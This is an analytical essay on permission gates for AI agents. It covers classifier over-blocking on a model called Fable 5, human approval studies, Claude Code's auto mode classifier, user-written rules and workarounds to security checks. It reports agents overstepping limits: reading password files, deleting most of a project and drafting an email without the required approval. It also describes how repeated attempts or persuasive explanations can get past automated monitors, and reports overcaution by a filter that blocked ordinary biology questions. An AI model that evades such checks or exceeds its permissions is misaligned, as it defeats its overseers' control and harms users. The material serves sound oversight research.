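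Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Even a small increase could matter, because false blocks add up over a long coding session.

At launch, the biology filter blocked almost all questions about biology, which Anthropic defended as the alternative to delaying the model by weeks or months. By August, *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) was describing the excessive blocking as a running joke and reporting that the filter had stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task.

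Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology redirections by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had consulted experts, rewritten the rules that separate allowed from restricted topics, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

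A cut of that size can make the remaining flags much more credible. Suppose 5 of every 100 redirected biology requests had been dangerous. If the update kept all five and removed 85 harmless ones, the share of correct flags would rise from 5 per cent to 33 per cent. But a filter can also redirect fewer requests because it misses more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and sensitive research, but it didn't publish the miss rates before and after the update.

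### Effects on users' trust

No published measure links any of these events to users' trust in Fable 5 or to how many people stopped using it. The complaints came from people who chose to post them. The Register put the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million, so even a tiny dissatisfied minority could post many complaints.

Usage figures would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic released them, because the model was unavailable for more than two weeks in June and some organisations had other reasons to avoid it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Microsoft restricted its staff's use because Anthropic required customers' prompts to be stored for up to 30 days.

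The outcry over a safeguard that affected 0.03 per cent of traffic is weak evidence that secrecy damages trust more than false alarms do. The safeguard was aimed at AI researchers, who were unusually likely to read the system card and had large audiences for their objections. Many of them also disliked the restriction itself. People affected by false alarms, such as a biology teacher whose questions were redirected for a week, may have given up on Fable 5 without telling anyone.

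### Verified access for professionals

Better classifiers can't remove every false alarm in biology, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question. Anthropic therefore considers who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with looser biology filters, and its Cyber Verification Program lets people who defend computer systems apply for fewer restrictions on Opus.

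Verification works by changing the base rate of malicious requests. Suppose a missed attack would do 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongly redirected question, so the gate should redirect any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. If one in 1,000 anonymous requests about a certain virus is malicious, the gate should redirect them all, but if only one in 100,000 requests from verified researchers is malicious, it should answer those. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups by their wording, so the better decision comes entirely from the identity check.

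These programmes have drawbacks. A student or independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for her, and an attacker who steals an account could get the looser filters and pass as a trusted user. Even with these programmes, as of December 2026, Anthropic's help page still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

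## Choosing whether a person, a standing rule or an automated check decides

The filters on Fable 5 blocked or redirected requests without consulting the user. Companies that build AI agents have more options. Before an agent deletes a file or sends an email, the software can ask the user, apply a rule written in advance, or have a second AI system review the action. Many products now combine all three, so a designer mainly has to choose which method to use for which actions.

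### What a 97 per cent approval rate proves

Users of coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate in Claude Code at 97 per cent in August, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported in March. In November, Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reported a rate of 97.1 per cent for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, based on a week of internal data. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 per cent of its actions, so 1,000 actions produced about 158 prompts and four or five refusals.

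Anthropic took its figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. One user refuses all 10, plus 290 harmless actions that she would rather do differently. Another refuses 300 prompts at random and most likely stops none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97 per cent. Override rates for hospital drug alerts have the same weakness.

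Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, a higher rate than for single commands. They could still be equally careful with both, since a plan contains many steps and one bad step can be enough to reject it. If users object to 3 per cent of individual steps, and reject any 16-step plan that contains a step they object to, they will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 per cent, of those plans. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, and the option in Anthropic's documentation reads "No, keep planning".

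Reviewing an agent's plans may still be a better use of people's attention than reviewing its individual commands. People can review a plan once, in ordinary language, before the agent has changed anything. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest that organisations could approve an agent's plans when its job is too broad for anyone to assess every possible action beforehand. Someone would then need to check that the agent's commands follow the plan.

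Approving actions one at a time is only one way to supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. A developer may approve an edit without reading it because she will read the finished code later and can undo the change. We can infer little from her approval about how she would treat a command that deletes a database. Finding that out requires asking people to approve dangerous commands and recording what they do.

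### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They knew only that it was a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated check.

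The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
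| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 per cent, only slightly more than the check stopped alone.

The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent (six of 116) of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands.

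The total of 943 also depends on whether the check or the user makes the final decision. If the check only passed suspicious commands to users to decide, and they answered as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands and stop the other 137. People would presumably take more care over a prompt that carried a warning, but the study didn't test that.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after at least 50 other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest. The average of 13.6 per cent is much closer to the early figure, so most testers probably met the command fairly early. The 5 per cent figure may be a better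 estimate for someone who runs agents all day.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result a week before it began making auto mode the default for most subscribers. It had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, because customers on its business plans who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes.

The testers were also not working on their own code. They lost nothing if a command wiped a borrowed environment, and they could reasonably assume that the organisers had made it safe. They might check commands more carefully on their own computers. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

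Besides, the study measured only how many dangerous commands the testers and the check each caught, not how many harmless ones they stopped. Anthropic had earlier found that auto mode blocks few harmless actions, but it gave no matching figure for the testers. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas oversteps by an agent trying to be helpful can be harder to spot. The check missed 11 per cent of the planted commands, compared with 17 per cent of the real oversteps in Anthropic's March test.

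Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to reverse it easily. If people working on their own code were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still catch only 41 per cent. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through.

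### Why players of a public game did better

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

Threats made up about 34 per cent of the commands in the game, so harmless commands outnumbered dangerous ones by about two to one. For a tester who had already answered 50 ordinary prompts, the ratio was 50 to one. The threshold formula for combining evidence with the odds of danger implies that a person should then want about 25 times as much evidence before refusing, if the harm from each kind of error stays the same. Some of the testers' leniency was therefore sensible given how rare danger is, but it stops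 being sensible when a mistake could destroy something valuable.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people who search images for rare targets, and they call it the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changes. They may also stop searching sooner. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect is hard to reduce and that even experts, such as radiologists and airport screeners, show it.

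Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. They had 60 people look for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of searches, and concluded that people miss rare targets mostly because their minds wander. The two explanations call for different remedies in a laboratory but lead to similar advice for approval prompts. A user who sees fewer prompts, with a larger share of them dangerous, has more reason to expect danger and less time to get bored.

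Feedback can make the effect worse. In some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, such as one on spotting road hazards, it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. An agent's user gets similar feedback whenever she approves an action and nothing bad happens. After several hundred such approvals, she has good evidence that approving is usually safe but almost no practice at recognising an unsafe action.

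The rarity of threats can't explain the whole difference between the game and Anthropic's study. Players had chosen to hunt for threats, while the testers thought they were there to write code. Some players also scored well by blocking too many safe commands. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The game also shows that suspicion doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Players missed only 12 per cent of obviously destructive commands, but 35 per cent of those that went beyond the task, such as opening a file of passwords. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65 per cent approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". Here the script, which the game displayed just above the prompt, sent data to an outside server. Yet 45 per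 cent of players refused to let the agent delete a folder called "dist", which normally holds files that the software can regenerate.

### When users write the rules

A standing rule lets someone decide once, at a quiet moment, instead of dozens of times in the middle of other work, so it should avoid both fatigue and the effect of rarity. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background.

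Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and announce the user's trip in public.

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group began by writing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind of action, they chose whether the assistant should do it automatically, ask first or never do it.

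| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group late in the study, but the results were similar without them.

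In the automated review group, the AI model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant and blocked none itself. This group did better than the rules group because its participants refused more often when asked, so the comparison doesn't mean that the model was good at blocking overreach.

Most of the rules left the decision to participants, who set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to automatic approval. The rules group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, automatic approval let 15 through, and participants were prompted to decide on the other 199. They approved 133 of those, so human approvals accounted for 90 per cent of the overreach that went ahead.

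That explains why the rules added little protection. The rules group did worse than people with no rules because its members were more willing to approve the prompts they saw. If they had approved the 199 prompts at the same rate as the group that decided everything, they would have approved about 80 and blocked 61 per cent of the overreach, about the same as that group. They may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, or have taken "ask first" to mean that they would normally agree. Yan's experiment can't distinguish between such reasons.

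Some of this overreach may have been welcome. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 people in the rules group who received that prompt approved it. But people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle several examples. People in the rules group later received 56 prompts for kinds of overreach that they themselves had said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24. All this took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at risk, so people might be stricter with their own accounts.

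### Making standing rules do more

A rule protects people from their later decisions only if it makes the decision for them. In Yan's study, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known what the rule would block, because they wrote their rules before seeing the day's actions. Yan proposes showing people examples of what each rule would send back to them, and how often. The software could also use past answers to suggest narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague while still asking about new recipients.

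Software teams already use rules to make many routine approval decisions. During a week of internal use at Amazon, rules decided about 70 per cent of actions in Kiro's new approval system. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

A standing rule works only if the software recognises when it applies. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule to ask before "git push", which uploads code to a shared copy, won't match the command if the agent puts an option between the two words. Broader rules avoid this problem but cover too much. OpenAI recommends rules for exact commands, such as "cargo test", rather than for every command that starts with "python", because a Python program can do almost anything.

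Rules in everyday language have to be translated into technical terms. If an AI model does this, even a rule that sounds absolute is only as dependable as the model. Yan built a system that used an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories such as sending and deleting. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have covered.

### How an automated check fits in

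Claude Code's auto mode uses rules where it can and the AI check where it must. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action passes through three tiers, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter:

1. Rules from the user or her company allow the action, deny it or require a prompt.
2. Actions that only read information, and edits to files in the folder where the agent is working, go ahead without review. A few protected files are exceptions.
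3. The AI classifier reviews nearly everything else.

Developers can review and reverse edits to project files with their usual tools, so checking each edit first would add delay for little benefit. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow any code to run, because those rules could let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve something. Anthropic also left out the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions. The classifier therefore sometimes lacks useful facts. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

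By default, the classifier blocks actions such as destroying files that existed before the session, changing a live service, or sending sensitive data elsewhere. A user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite that branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. No message can lift the block on sending secrets outside the company, so the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

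Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had missed and found that most were errors about consent. The classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. The user knows what she meant, so she could probably catch some of these errors if the prompt clearly described the action's effect.

### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. The user also sees a notice and can allow a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and manual prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

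A limit on repeated attempts is useful because each attempt gives the agent another chance to get past the check. Suppose the check misses 11 per cent of dangerous actions. If an agent tried several different ones and the check's errors were independent, the chance that at least one would get through would be 30 per cent after three attempts and 69 per cent after ten. Real attempts would resemble each other, so the increase would probably be smaller.

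However, under the limit, the most suspicious cases go to a person, and in Anthropic's study people did much worse than the check. After three blocks, a user should be more alert than a tester who expected nothing, but only if she noticed them. If she is annoyed that the agent stopped, she may approve the action just so the agent continues.

In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit on blocked actions if nobody was present to decide what to do. Anthropic's documentation from November says that the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but it also removes the protection that the limit gave against repeated attempts.

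Amazon and OpenAI have built similar systems that involve the user in different ways. "Approve for me" in Amazon's Kiro, which is off by default, applies the user's rules and sends any action they don't cover to an AI reviewer. The reviewer can allow the action, block it, or ask the user when it is unsure. If three consecutive steps each contain a blocked action, Kiro goes back to prompting the user and explains why.

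In a week of internal use, about 30 per cent of actions went to Kiro's reviewer, which referred roughly 2 per cent of those to the user. That is about 60 prompts per 10,000 actions, compared with 1,580 under the old system, although the two figures come from different weeks and may cover different kinds of use. If the reviewer's doubts are well founded, a much larger share of the remaining prompts should involve real dangers. People should then take them more seriously, but Giri and Raina don't report whether they do.

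OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the files and networks a program can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer caught 90 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent had been too eager, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security.

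### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model then rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting records from a live database.

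Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was in all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 200 of 10,000 manual approval sessions and 600 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 13 of the flagged manual sessions and 14 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode's advantage disappears if the systems flag its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flag each kind. If they flag auto mode sessions less often, its advantage would be larger than these shares suggest.

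Users also choose their mode, and may do so according to the risk. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that could do serious damage, even when the users are careful. The AI model that rated the harm may also overlook the same problems as the AI check. Assigning users to the two modes at random would address the difference in work, and counting harm across all sessions would address the flagging.

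### The objection that automated checks are opaque

A user can read a rule and remember her own decision, but she can't easily inspect an AI model's judgement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. It found that the commercial products often made users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that offered little transparency or control.

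Sometimes users didn't know that a reviewer was involved. When Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude inferred permission from their request and created an email draft without asking them. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex was more open about automated review, which had a separate setting that was off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in the session.

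Using an AI reviewer without telling users undermines their trust, even when its decisions are good. If a user chose "Needs approval" and sees no prompt, she will assume the agent has done nothing that required one, and may skip checks she would otherwise have made. Michael and Roesner conclude that any permission system must tell users when and how it uses AI to make these decisions.

Claude Code's auto mode meets part of that demand. Users can see when it is on, review recent blocks, and read and edit the classifier's rules. But the reason given for a block is usually just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The rules are written in ordinary language for a model to interpret, so users can't tell from reading them exactly what the model will do. Users also get no notice when the classifier allows an action, so they can find and report false blocks much more easily than actions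 it wrongly allowed.

Twelve of the 21 proposals enforce their rules without relying on an AI model's judgement, which makes them more predictable. But none fully combines this with little effort for the user and a mathematically precise way of stating the rules. For now, a designer who wants predictable decisions has to write narrow rules for the most important cases and accept a less transparent check for the rest.

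### Matching the gate to the action

Human review takes a lot of time when it covers every action. Of the 1,053 commands in Anthropic's study, testers caught six that the check had missed, or about one in 175. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and people do no better than the testers, a user would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one danger that the check would have let through. At five seconds each, that would take more than 240 hours.

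Human review makes more sense for a decision that comes up twice a month, because the user has time to think, knows the system at stake, and hasn't just clicked through 50 harmless prompts. No study here compares people with an automated check under those conditions, so the case for human review of rare, serious actions rests partly on judgement. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend automated policies for low-risk, reversible actions and human decisions for actions with large, irreversible effects.

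Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes three Anthropic customers that already divide the work this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks every action himself when the agent can change live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use rules to forbid the most dangerous deletion commands. A manager at Garner Health won't let the agent send messages to other people without his approval. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their experience shows that the arrangement is workable, but not that it prevents accidents.

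Asking a person to approve an action can remove the automated check on it. If a user marks an action as "always ask", Kiro skips the AI review and relies on the user's answer. Claude Code also applies such rules before the classifier. The person may then be the only safeguard on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. By the testers' figures, that would mean stopping 143 dangerous commands instead of 943. It is safer to run the automated check first, then ask the person about the serious actions that pass it. The person should be able to overrule a block only by taking a separate, deliberate step.

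Actions that are easy to undo may not even need a prompt. Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it. This interrupts the user less than a prompt would.

The table applies this reasoning to an agent that does office work and writes code. It is an inference from the evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Can someone undo it? | Cost of a mistake | How often it comes up | What should decide | Example |
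|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Low | Constantly | A rule that allows it | Editing a document with saved versions |
| Easily | Moderate | Often | A countdown, then automatic approval | Moving a meeting |
| With some work | Moderate | Often | An automated check | Installing new software |
| No | High | Often | An automated check that refers doubtful cases to a person | Sending customer records to a partner |
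| No | High | Rarely | An automated check, then a person | Paying a supplier's new bank account |
| No | Severe, and no task requires it | At any frequency | A rule that forbids it | Publishing passwords |

The same command can belong in different rows. Deleting a folder is trivial if the software can rebuild its contents, but serious if the folder holds the only copy of a firm's accounts. A designer can often move an action to a safer row, for example by saving a copy before every deletion or holding each payment for a day. Willison responded to auto mode by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

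## How people get round a gate, and how to notice

A gate checks only the actions that pass through it. When a check slows people down, some of them mute it, switch it off, approve everything or do the task somewhere it doesn't apply. Many of them still care about safety, so a company that treats every workaround as carelessness will often fix the wrong thing.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended largely on the burden and benefits they expected from complying. People will put up with only so much effort for the sake of security, and the researchers call this limited tolerance the compliance budget.

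*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the idea, adds that the effort people perceive matters more than the effort an observer could measure, and that it builds up over all their security tasks. Suppose the payment gate adds 20 seconds to each of 30 invoices a day, or ten minutes in total. The accounts clerk may accept that in a quiet week, but may find it too much if she has also had to change three passwords and sit through a training course.

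People can therefore start to skip one gate because of another. A new confirmation box on travel bookings might leave the clerk with less patience for checking bank details. Seventeen interviews can't show how much checking any one person will tolerate, but they do suggest that a designer should count the checks her users already face.

### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, put numbers on the trade-off. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that security advice does more harm than good unless

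cost of the effort < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

One of his examples is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours sorting out the damage. The average loss was therefore 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.2 minutes per user per year. Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year to save at most 2.2. Even advice that stopped phishing completely would have to take less than 0.4 seconds a day to be worth the time.

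Victims could also lose money, but US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if she reported the theft within two days, and the large banks promised to refund everything. Warnings about faulty website certificates did even worse by Herley's test, because he found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

Attacks and browsers have changed a lot since 2009, so the figures are out of date. The method is still useful because it makes the designer estimate how often the danger occurs and how much time the check takes from everyone else. Herley wanted security experts to rank their advice and withdraw whatever no longer addressed a real harm, but he didn't conclude that the advice was wrong.

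### Costs that fall on someone else

The main objection to this argument is that a user's own calculation can leave out other people's losses. A bank that refunds a stolen payment, for example, still loses the money. Herley partly allowed for this by comparing users' total effort with total losses, but an employee at a gate has no reason to make that comparison.

Suppose the clerk takes three minutes to check a held invoice, which costs the firm $1.50 of her time. If one held invoice in 500 is forged, and the average forgery is for $5,000, paying without checking costs the firm $10 on average, so the firm should want the check. But the clerk loses none of that $10, and she takes the call when a supplier complains about a late payment.

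Workarounds can also make the security team's work harder. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) point out in *Learning from “Shadow Security”* that widespread non-compliance creates noise that hides the signs of an attack. If half the staff borrow each other's logins, the security team can learn very little from a login on an unfamiliar computer.

Security teams use other people's resources too. A daily one-minute check for 2,000 employees takes 33 hours of work a day, none of which comes out of the security team's budget. The team may therefore add checks that aren't worth the time they take, just as the clerk may skip checks that are. Appealing to her sense of duty won't correct either mistake, so someone has to weigh the time against the benefit for the whole company.

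### Shadow security

Kirlappos and colleagues analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 47 said following the rules slowed down their work, and 53 said security measures had blocked their work. Most of the people who described such blocks had turned to practices the company hadn't prescribed.

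The researchers call these substitutes shadow security, because employees design them to be safe but the official security staff can't see them. One employee without an encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the file afterwards. Another 37 people wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and took some care over where they kept the paper.

Such substitutes are often weaker than the people using them think. Deleting a file from a USB stick after use doesn't help if the employee loses the stick on the way. Teams can also develop different habits, because staff often learn about security from their managers, who may know little more than they do. The three managers in the study said they had received no security training.

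The participants had answered a notice in the company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The counts measure how many people mentioned a problem, not how often it occurred. Even so, the study gives a company good reason not to take a lack of complaints as proof that a control works. Eight participants felt that the concerns they reported had gone unnoticed. People who expect no answer may stop reporting problems and solve them in their own way.

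### Silencing the alarm

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, later told investigators that the crew had kept the general alarm in "inhibited" mode. Detectors still reported problems to a control panel but didn't set off the alarm throughout the rig. Williams had been told that managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., according to *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (Los Angeles Times, 2010). He said he had complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

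Transocean, the rig's owner, denied that this was an oversight or a matter of convenience. In a statement reported by Fox News, it said the individual alarms worked, the bridge monitored them, and a person there sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. The company added that too many false alarms can be a safety risk.

The two accounts largely agree on how the system worked. Someone had to notice the panel and decide to wake the crew, which added a human step when people were likely to be busiest. Inhibiting some detectors was reasonable. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* mentions the welding shop, where smoke is normal, and cabins where shower steam might set off a detector. This doesn't show that an automatic alarm would have saved any of the 11.

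Safety authorities silence alarms as well. In 1997 Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. A ground system could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had switched it off around the airport to reduce nuisance alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the flight crew and listed the switched-off warning as a contributing factor.

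In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied scanners that check a drug's barcode and a patient's wristband against the prescription. Some nurses turned off the sound so that it wouldn't disturb patients, but they could then miss a warning about the wrong drug or the wrong patient. Similarly, a driver who switches off a lane-departure warning because it beeps on every narrow road could miss a warning when the car really is drifting out of its lane.

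The nurses in the hospital objected to the noise, not the check. A handheld scanner that vibrated could have warned them without waking patients.

### Granting blanket permission

When an AI agent asks for approval, users can often choose to allow all similar actions in future. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command.

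If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Other figures count different things:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Claude Code users who had ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive Claude Code sessions that began with permission checks off | 25% |
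| Interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version that began with approvals off, in one week | 13.4% |

The 62 per cent combines people who stopped the prompts for one harmless command with people who turned them all off. The other two figures count sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the sessions. Giri and Raina explain that many Kiro users switched approvals off after being interrupted too often during long tasks. But some people may have done so inside an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of those who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant them in such an environment.

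Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of misused file access, and the agent had automatic approval in 80 of them, or 28 per cent. That figure alone doesn't show that turning off prompts raises the risk, because 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions began with checks off. If automatic approval made damage much more likely, its share of the damage reports should be well above its share of ordinary use. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the reports cover 13 products and more than two years.

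A clearer danger is that a permission can outlast the reason for it. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Anthropic's auto mode suspends broad permission rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user changes mode, when she may have forgotten writing them.

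### Approving without reading

Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug before the first gives it. Koppel and colleagues found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed it without reviewing the medication, so the record contains two names although only one person has checked.

An approval rate can't show how often this happens, but Salerno and colleagues asked developers about it. Of the 107 who answered, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

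The 18 interviews help explain why. One developer had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, would read nothing and just test the finished code. A third pointed out that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a fast tool.

The same people can become careful again when the situation changes, so it would be a mistake to sort them into careful and careless types. In the survey, 64 per cent paid more attention to unexpected requests, and 31 per cent were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees who gave blanket approval still kept passwords or sensitive code off limits.

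Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are. Seventy per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, but far fewer said they read the requests carefully.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Suppose a tired developer clicks "allow" 40 times on a busy afternoon. Software that learned from those clicks could make approval a standing rule, which would still apply on days when she had time to read the requests.

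### Moving to another tool

People can also leave the gate in place and do the work somewhere else. In the shadow security interviews, 13 people described staff using colleagues' accounts because new ones took so long to set up. One new team member got access after roughly four months, when he was about to leave. Another 12 people kept copies of active files on their own laptops because of problems with the company's remote connection.

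People can get round a gate in the same way with unapproved AI tools. If a company blocks an AI service on its computers, an employee with a report due can use a personal account on her phone. The company's log then shows a successful block, even though her report has gone to a service the company has no agreement with.

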